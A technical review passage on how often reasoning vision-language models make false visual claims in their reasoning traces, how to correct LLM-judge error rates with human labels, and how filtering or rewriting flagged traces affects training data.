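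The model answered 20.1% of RealWorldQA questions incorrectly. If the pooled share applied there, perception would be the main failure in about 13% of all responses. This is a rough estimate, since the real share for that benchmark could be quite different. It would also be a lower bound on responses with at least one false visual claim, because it leaves out false claims that did not make the answer wrong.

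Training on HopChain's questions corrected perception and reasoning errors roughly in proportion to how often each occurred. The corrected perception errors included misread charts and text, misidentified objects, and mistakes about positions and counts.

### Wrong answers on perception tests

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from, using five benchmarks that focus on perception or hallucination (MMVP, MMEvalPro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL). The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters. Every reasoning model did worse overall than the model it was trained from. In a comparison of training methods on four benchmarks, the original models scored highest, models trained with RL alone came second, and models trained with SFT followed by RL scored lowest.

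They describe this as an increase in hallucination, but the scores come from final answers. On RH-Bench, a new benchmark, a multiple-choice answer counts as right if it matches the correct option. For an open question, GPT-4o compares the response with the correct answer and scores it from 0 to 6, with scores below 3 counted as hallucinations.

This rule counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the model described everything correctly, and ignores invented objects if the model picks the right option. Liu and colleagues' examples include both misperception and misreasoning. In one, the reasoning model counts three people where there are four. In another, it starts to rely on what is usually true and overlooks visual evidence from earlier in its trace. A trace with the second kind of error might contain no false description of the image.

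There is also no common set of claims to compare. A model without reasoning training may make one visual claim in a short answer, while a reasoning model may make twenty. If the reasoning model gets more answers wrong, we know that writing more didn't help it on these questions, but we don't know whether a larger share of its claims was false.

Liu and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including the four whose UPR is known, on the perception half of RH-Bench, which has 500 questions. Accuracy was 63.3% for ThinkLite-VL, 62.3% for Ocean-R1, 62.0% for MM-Eureka and 59.2% for OpenVLThinker. OpenVLThinker's accuracy was the lowest of the four, in line with its high UPR, although it had the best accuracy on MMVP in the study by Uppaal and colleagues. This discrepancy makes it more plausible that answer format affected the MMVP scores. However, the differences are small, and with 500 questions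 each accuracy could be off by about 4 points.

Newer models don't clearly show the same decline. Wang and colleagues report scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B before and after RL without HopChain's questions. Neither model's score fell on any of seven benchmarks of general questions about images. The larger model's HallusionBench score, for example, rose from 65.8% to 67.5%. But both models had already been through SFT, so these results show only that RL didn't reduce accuracy further, not how a reasoning model compares with one that never learned to reason at length.

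### The figures side by side

The table has no row for training traces, because survival rates and benchmark accuracy don't measure false visual claims. The row for R1-Onevision-7B gives the CHAIR_I scores from the two teams that tested it.

| Source | Figure | Unit | Reference and judge | Model and task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | 6.9% to 11.8% unfaithful | Perception steps | The image, read by Claude 4 Sonnet | Four 7B reasoning models on MMVP | 2025 |
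| Uppaal and colleagues | 8.4%, 13.4% and 22.0% unfaithful | Perception steps | The image, read by Claude 4 Sonnet | ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, MMEvalPro and HallusionBench | 2025 |
| Uppaal and colleagues | About 18% unfaithful (calculated from averages) | Perception steps | The image, read by two people | ThinkLite-VL on 300 MMEvalPro questions | 2025 |
| Ma and colleagues; Kong and colleagues | 9.4%; 7.6% hallucinated | Object mentions | An object list, by word matching | R1-Onevision-7B | 2026 |
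| Wang and colleagues, as reported by The Decoder | 64.9% mainly perception errors | Wrong responses | The correct answer, compared by annotators | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 24 benchmarks | 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | 36.7% to 51.3% wrong | Final answers | The correct answer, by option matching or GPT-4o | Nine reasoning models on RH-Bench perception questions | 2025 |

We can compare the four models in the top row because they had the same questions, judge and unit. We can also compare ThinkLite-VL's results on three benchmarks, as long as we read them as differences between tasks. The human figure and the judge's 13.4% on MMEvalPro are comparable enough to suggest that the judge is lenient, but not to measure by how much. We can rank the nine models on RH-Bench by their answers.

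These figures can't be compared across sources. A UPR of 8.4% isn't better than a CHAIR_I of 9.4%, because a perception step may contain a wrong color or count, which CHAIR doesn't check. ThinkLite-VL's 36.7% wrong answers and 8.4% UPR also don't imply that it hallucinates four times as often in its answers as in its reasoning.

### Length and position

A longer trace can contain more false claims because it contains more claims, because its claims are less accurate, or both. The two effects multiply:

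false claims per trace = claims per trace × share of claims that are false

Suppose a model's short traces have 20 claims, 2 of them false, and its long traces have 40 claims, 6 of them false. The long traces have three times as many false claims, partly because they make twice as many claims and partly because the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. Most of the evidence on length can't separate these two causes, because it comes from final answers.

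Liu and colleagues changed the length of traces in three ways. They limited the number of tokens, made the model continue by adding "Wait", and adjusted its internal activations. For the last method, they averaged the activations over long traces and over short traces at each layer of the model, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing:

*S*_steered = *S* + α (*S*_long − *S*_short)

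Here *S* is the activation at that layer, and α ranges from −0.15 to 0.15. Positive values of α lengthen the traces, and negative values shorten them.

Across five models and six benchmarks, accuracy usually rose with trace length at first and then fell. Longer traces worked best for math questions, while short or moderate ones worked best for questions about perception and hallucination. Removing the reasoning but keeping its format lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, so a limited amount of reasoning seems to help more than its errors hurt, even on perception questions.

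These experiments are better than comparing naturally long and short traces, because long traces often come from hard questions. But adjusting activations may change more than length. If the long traces in the sample came from harder questions, the difference *S*_long − *S*_short could also make the model behave as if a question were hard, for example by doubting correct observations. This doubt might then cause the lower accuracy of very long traces.

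Liu and colleagues also found that attention to the image falls as a trace grows. In one example, a model correctly reports a gray wall at normal length but answers incorrectly when made to write more. Some decline is unavoidable, because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all its input and a longer trace takes up more of it. But attention to the instructions rose at the same time, so that can't be the whole explanation. Less attention to the image doesn't by itself show that later claims are less accurate.

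Wang and colleagues grouped responses by length and found that HopChain's questions helped most in the longest ones, where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The baseline must have been right less than half the time in that group. This result fits the idea that errors build up over a long trace, but it would also appear if the model wrote the most on questions it couldn't solve. Wang and colleagues also grouped each model's responses by their own length, so the longest group may contain different questions for each model.

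UPR is a better starting point because it already corrects for the number of perception steps. OpenVLThinker has the highest UPR of the four models on MMVP and also wrote the longest responses to RH-Bench's perception questions, averaging 187.7 (apparently tokens). But MM-Eureka, which has the lowest UPR, came second at 139.6, ahead of ThinkLite-VL at 110.4 and Ocean-R1 at 90.4. So among the three models trained only with RL, the one that wrote the most had the lowest UPR. This comparison is inconclusive because it covers only four models and uses different questions for UPR and length, but it shows no sign that models that write more also make more errors per perception step.

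A pooled UPR also can't show whether later steps in a trace are less reliable than earlier ones. In image captions, hallucinated objects tend to come later, partly because models leave small and obscure objects until the end. Uppaal and colleagues' classifier for early steps did worse on later ones, which suggests that errors look different inside the model as a trace continues but isn't evidence that they become more common.

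A direct test would have one model answer each question several times at different lengths, and would then check every visual claim. If claims 1 to 10 were equally accurate in short and long traces, but claims 31 to 40 were less accurate than the early claims in the same traces, position would be the likely cause of the drop, unless the later claims were about harder details.

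## What checker errors do to reported rates and filtered data

Claude 4 Sonnet judged 8.4% of ThinkLite-VL's perception steps on MMVP to be unfaithful. Some of those flags may be false alarms, and the judge may also have passed some false steps. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 8.4%, depending on which mistake is more common:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

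Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge's counts per trace with people's counts, so the judge's sensitivity and specificity for single steps are unknown. The values for both in this table are assumptions, with sensitivity fixed at 0.70.

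| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate for an observed 8.4% |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 0.98 | 9.4% |
| 0.95 | 5.2% |
| 0.90 | −2.7% |

A judge with a specificity of 0.90 would flag about 10% of the steps even if all of them were true. That is more than the observed rate of 8.4%, so that rate alone can't show that any step is false.

The two UPRs for MMEvalPro, about 18% from people and 13.4% from the judge, give a little information about the judge's error rates. If both figures described the same questions, a sensitivity of 0.70 would imply a specificity of about 0.99 and a corrected rate of 10.7% on MMVP. But the questions differed, and a sensitivity of 0.50 with a specificity of 0.95 would fit the two figures just as well.

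### How many flags are right

Even a judge with few false alarms can be wrong about most of the claims it flags, because true claims greatly outnumber false ones. Suppose 5% of 2,000 claims are false, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 70 of the 100 false claims and 95 of the 1,900 true ones, so only 42% of its 165 flags are right. With a specificity of 0.98, the share would be 65%.

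These assumptions may overstate the accuracy of small judges. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested models trained to grade reasoning step by step. On perception steps, the 7B grader reached an F1 of 70.3, compared with 56.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this training. Graders trained without labels for perception steps tended to pass all of them and scored 33.3. A grader that passes every step would get this score if half the steps were false and F1 were averaged over true and false steps. If both conditions hold, the 7B grader's sensitivity and specificity average a little over 70%, compared with 82.5% for the assumed values.

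### Correcting a rate with human labels

An auditor can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, rather than assume them, by having people label a random subsample of the claims the judge has checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating both rates from such labels, applying the Rogan–Gladen correction, and reporting a confidence interval that reflects the limited size of both the judged and labeled sets.

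Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For a hallucination rate, the calculation is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabeled claims − (judge's rate on the labeled claims − human rate on the labeled claims)

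Suppose the judge flags 8.4% of 10,000 claims as false. People label another 500 claims and find 26 false, or 5.2%. The judge flags 18 of those 26 and 24 of the 474 true claims, which is 8.4% of the 500. Its rate on the labeled claims is 3.2 points too high, and subtracting that from its rate on the 10,000 gives a corrected rate of 5.2%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that determines how much the judge contributes:

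corrected rate = human rate on the labeled claims + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabeled claims − judge's rate on the labeled claims)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary PPI estimate. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and is about 0.39 in this example.

The following intervals come from the standard large-sample formulas and treat the claims as independent.

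| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 8.4% | 7.9% to 8.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 5.2% | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2% | 1.8% to 8.6% |
| PPI | 5.2% | 2.9% to 7.5% |
| PPI++ | 5.2% | 3.5% to 6.9% |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval covers only sampling error, not the judge's bias. The order of the corrected methods is consistent with theory: *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

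Surprisingly, two of the three corrections do worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, but the judge's 10,000 verdicts add only about as much information as 170 more human labels would. When false claims are rare, a judge has to be very accurate to be worth correcting. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if the true rate is 5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

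A judge may still be worth using, because it shows which claims to look at and helps compare types of claims that are too rare to compare in a small labeled sample. But an auditor who needs only one overall rate may do nearly as well by labeling a few hundred claims without a judge.

### Choosing which claims to label

PPI needs a labeled sample with the same share of false claims as the dataset. If the auditor seeks out false claims, so that half of the 500 labeled claims are false, the judge's rate on them will be about 12.5 points too low. PPI would add those points to 8.4% and give a rate of about 21%. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased here, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labeled sample and the dataset. Planted errors would break that condition if they are easier to spot than real ones.

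Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between true and false claims when using the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the assumed error values, the rule gives roughly four or five true claims for every false one. True claims get more labels because about three quarters of the variance in the example comes from uncertainty about specificity. When 95% of the claims are true, even a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate.

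### Comparing two datasets or models

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. The smaller *J* is, the more this division magnifies any mistake in the assumed error values.

The correction can be wrong when an auditor measures the judge's error rates on one dataset and applies them to another. Suppose two datasets both have a true rate of 5%, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the first and 0.93 on the second, perhaps because the second has more small objects. The observed rates are 8.3% and 10.2%. Correcting both with the first dataset's error rates gives 5.0% and 7.9%, which widens the false difference from 1.9 points to 2.9.

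Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in practice. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one comparison in the case study, using the same error values across models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model, with a confidence interval. The published UPRs for the four 7B models all come from one judge, so the ranking depends on that judge making mistakes at similar rates on all four.

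### Claims from the same trace

The intervals above are probably too narrow, because errors within a trace tend to occur together. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, several later claims may be wrong for the same reason. When each trace has *k* claims and the correlation between the errors of two claims in a trace is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) ρ

If the 500 labeled claims come from 25 traces with 20 claims each, and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, and the interval for the human labels alone widens from 3.3%–7.1% to about 1.9%–8.5%. Labeling two claims from each of 250 traces would avoid most of this widening, although people would have to look at ten times as many images.

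An auditor can account for the correlation with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data. Fiedler advises resampling whatever unit matches the design of the evaluation. For an audit, that means drawing whole traces with replacement, with all their claims, and recalculating the corrected rate. The auditor should draw labeled and unlabeled traces separately. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

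In some datasets, traces are also correlated because many come from the same image. Liao and colleagues made 30,295 training examples from 500 images, or about 60 per image. A mistake in one image description could affect many of that image's traces, so for a dataset like this it is safer to resample by image, keeping all of each image's traces together.

### Filtering out traces with any flag

The simplest way to clean a dataset with the judge's flags is to drop every flagged trace, but traces with more claims are more likely to get a false alarm. With specificity 0.95 and independent errors, an error-free trace with *k* claims is kept with probability 0.95^*k*. The next table also assumes a sensitivity of 0.70 and a 5% chance that each claim is false.

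| | Traces with 5 claims | Traces with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free traces that the filter discards | 23% | 64% |
| All traces that the filter keeps | 65% | 18% |
| Error-free share before filtering | 77% | 36% |
| Error-free share after filtering | 92% | 72% |

The filter removes errors, but if the dataset started with equal numbers of short and long traces, 78% of the remaining traces would be short. A student model trained on them might learn to describe less, which alone could lower its hallucination rate per trace. The filter would also remove traces about small or unusual objects more often, because checkers raise more false alarms about them.

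*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) has a similarly strict rule. A VLM judge scores each trace on visual grounding and three other criteria, and the trace must get full marks on all four. If a good trace had an independent 90% chance of full marks on each criterion, about a third of the good traces would fail.

Filtering doesn't always favor short traces. *ProSR* (2026) reports results for three collections of spatial reasoning traces, using a filter that kept between 38.6% and 51.2% of each. The average length fell by about 2% in two collections and rose by 16% in the third, from 204.9 to 237.5. The filter favors traces that refer to positions in the scene, which may explain why long ones survived. An auditor can check for a bias toward short traces by comparing lengths and numbers of claims before and after filtering.

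Requiring two judges to flag a claim would reduce the losses. If their errors were independent, the combined specificity would be 0.9975, and the filter would discard only 5% of error-free traces with 20 claims. But the combined sensitivity would fall to 0.49, so about half of the false claims would get through.

People should also label a sample of what the filter rejects, because the kept examples can't show how many good ones it threw away. *VisionFoundry* (2026), a project that trains VLMs on synthetic images, reports manual labels for all 140 candidates in a complete run of its image filter, including the 40 that the filter rejected.

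### Deleting or rewriting flagged sentences

There are gentler ways to handle a flag than dropping the trace.

| Treatment | Cost of a false alarm | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the trace | All of its good sentences | Bias toward short traces |
| Delete the sentence | One true sentence | Later text may depend on it |
| Keep the sentence but exclude it from the loss | No training on one true sentence | The student still reads the false sentence as context |
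| Rewrite the sentence | Nothing, or a new error | Later text may still follow from the old version |

With the assumed error values, deleting every flagged claim would lower the share of false claims from 5% to 1.6% and remove 5% of the true ones. The damage to the text is harder to predict. If the filter deletes "There is a pear behind it" but leaves "No, I was wrong about the pear", the retraction no longer makes sense. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes the same danger in shortening reasoning traces. A trace that loses a step the answer depends on still looks like a valid training example, because the correct answer is attached at the end.

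Light cuts may be harmless in themselves. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% of tokens that a scoring model ranked least important and trained reasoning VLMs on the result. Orsta-R1, the model they examined most closely, had lower hallucination scores with these cuts than without them. But the scoring model mostly removes function words and transitions, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of deleting whole observations.

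Uppaal and colleagues tested rewriting. A detector looks for the first unfaithful step in the trace, and the model that wrote the step gets up to three attempts to replace it. The model then writes the rest of the trace again from that point, and the detector checks the new text. This avoids leaving conclusions that follow from a deleted observation. They tried three detectors with ThinkLite-VL on the 300 questions in MMVP:

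| Detector | UPR | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

The two large detectors lowered UPR by similar amounts, but the model answered 14 more questions correctly with Claude and 9 fewer with Qwen. With only 300 questions, either change could be due to chance. Accuracy with Claude also rose on the two larger benchmarks, from 78.7% to 82.8% on MMEvalPro and from 55.3% to 64.3% on HallusionBench, so the benefit for this model is probably real.

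The UPR is less certain, because the final judge was Claude 4 Sonnet. Steps rewritten until one Claude model accepts them will tend to pass a related model too, even where both misread the image. This can't explain the whole drop, since UPR was nearly the same with Qwen, which isn't a Claude model, as the detector. But vaguer sentences would lower UPR with either detector, because "there is an animal" is easier to get right than "there is a brown dog".

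Rewriting also often fails. Of 5,532 steps the method tried to replace, 2,217 (40%) still didn't pass after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suspect the model couldn't see the detail well enough to describe it. The checker may also have rejected some true steps. After the third failure, the method continues with the last version. This is reasonable when a user is waiting for an answer, but a developer building a dataset could drop the trace instead. *SpatialTraceGen* (2025) applies step-by-step checking to training data, with GPT-4o as the verifier. It also accepts a step after a set number of attempts, so its finished traces can contain steps that never passed.

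Uppaal and colleagues did all their rewriting at inference and didn't train a model on the rewritten traces. For caption-bridged traces, the rewriter would also have to be a VLM, because the text-only model that wrote them can't check them against the image.

### Training on filtered data

No published study seems to have trained the same model on visually filtered and unfiltered versions of the same caption-bridged traces. The closest controlled comparison uses questions and answers about scientific figures. *VeriSciQA* (2025) trained a model on three sets of 20,272 pairs each:

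| Training set | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | −0.37 |
| Filtered by text checks | +0.24 |
| Filtered by text checks and then against the image | +2.05 |

The check against the image kept only about 36% of the pairs that had passed the text checks. All three sets were the same size, so the gain came from which pairs they contained. But a wrong answer in a question–answer pair directly teaches the model that answer, while a false remark in a long trace with a correct answer might do much less harm.

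*GeoThought* (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered reasoning traces for geometry problems. Adding 7,445 unfiltered traces to an existing set raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 0.03 points, while adding only the traces that passed the filter raised it by 5.00 points. The filter checked answers, so the result supports answer checking, which caption-bridged pipelines already do.

There is also evidence that training on wrong traces does little harm to accuracy. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained text-only models on math traces that had all reached wrong answers. These models gained 94.7% as much accuracy as models trained on correct traces. A wrong answer can follow many correct steps, and the result may not hold for images, but a visual filter probably won't raise benchmark scores much.

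The filter could still improve the student's traces. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, training on another model's traces improved the answers but made the written reasoning worse. Even when the answers were correct both before and after training, the reasoning contained more errors afterward. An experiment on filtering should therefore measure false claims as well as accuracy, and compare the filtered set with a random subset of the same size and similar trace lengths.

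*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) comes closer to filtering traces by their visual claims. The VLM writes its own traces, each with a caption. The method checks the captions and keeps only the traces that pass. If the caption passes but the conclusion is wrong, the VLM gets the verified caption and reasons again. Because of this retry, comparing the method with an answer filter wouldn't isolate the effect of the visual check.

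Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the image, the question and the correct answer, and had it correct hallucinated sentences in a model's trace. They then trained the model that wrote the trace to prefer the corrected version. Both CHAIR scores fell for all five models tested. Orsta-R1 had the largest drop, from 40.7% to 35.3% on CHAIR_S and from 8.5% to 6.9% on CHAIR_I. Its descriptions also became longer, so shorter output doesn't explain the drop.

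This is the best evidence so far that correcting visual claims in traces can reduce hallucination in the student. But the training also included the shortened traces and deliberately induced hallucinations as bad examples, and none of the main ablations removed only the corrections. The CHAIR test also used image descriptions, so the result may not carry over to traces that solve a problem.

Even if a filter removed every false claim, the remaining data might still teach a model to hallucinate. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained LLaVA models on data from Qwen3-VL, which sees more detail than they do. Their POPE scores fell below the 85.87 they had before training, and fell further as the researchers added more data, although Qwen3-VL scored 88.91. The paper's explanation is that a student model trained on details it can't see learns to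 guess them. Qwen3-VL's mistakes could also have caused some of the harm. If the explanation is right, a true sentence about a tiny sign in the background could teach a weak student to invent signs, so a developer would have to check both that a detail is in the image and that the student can see it.
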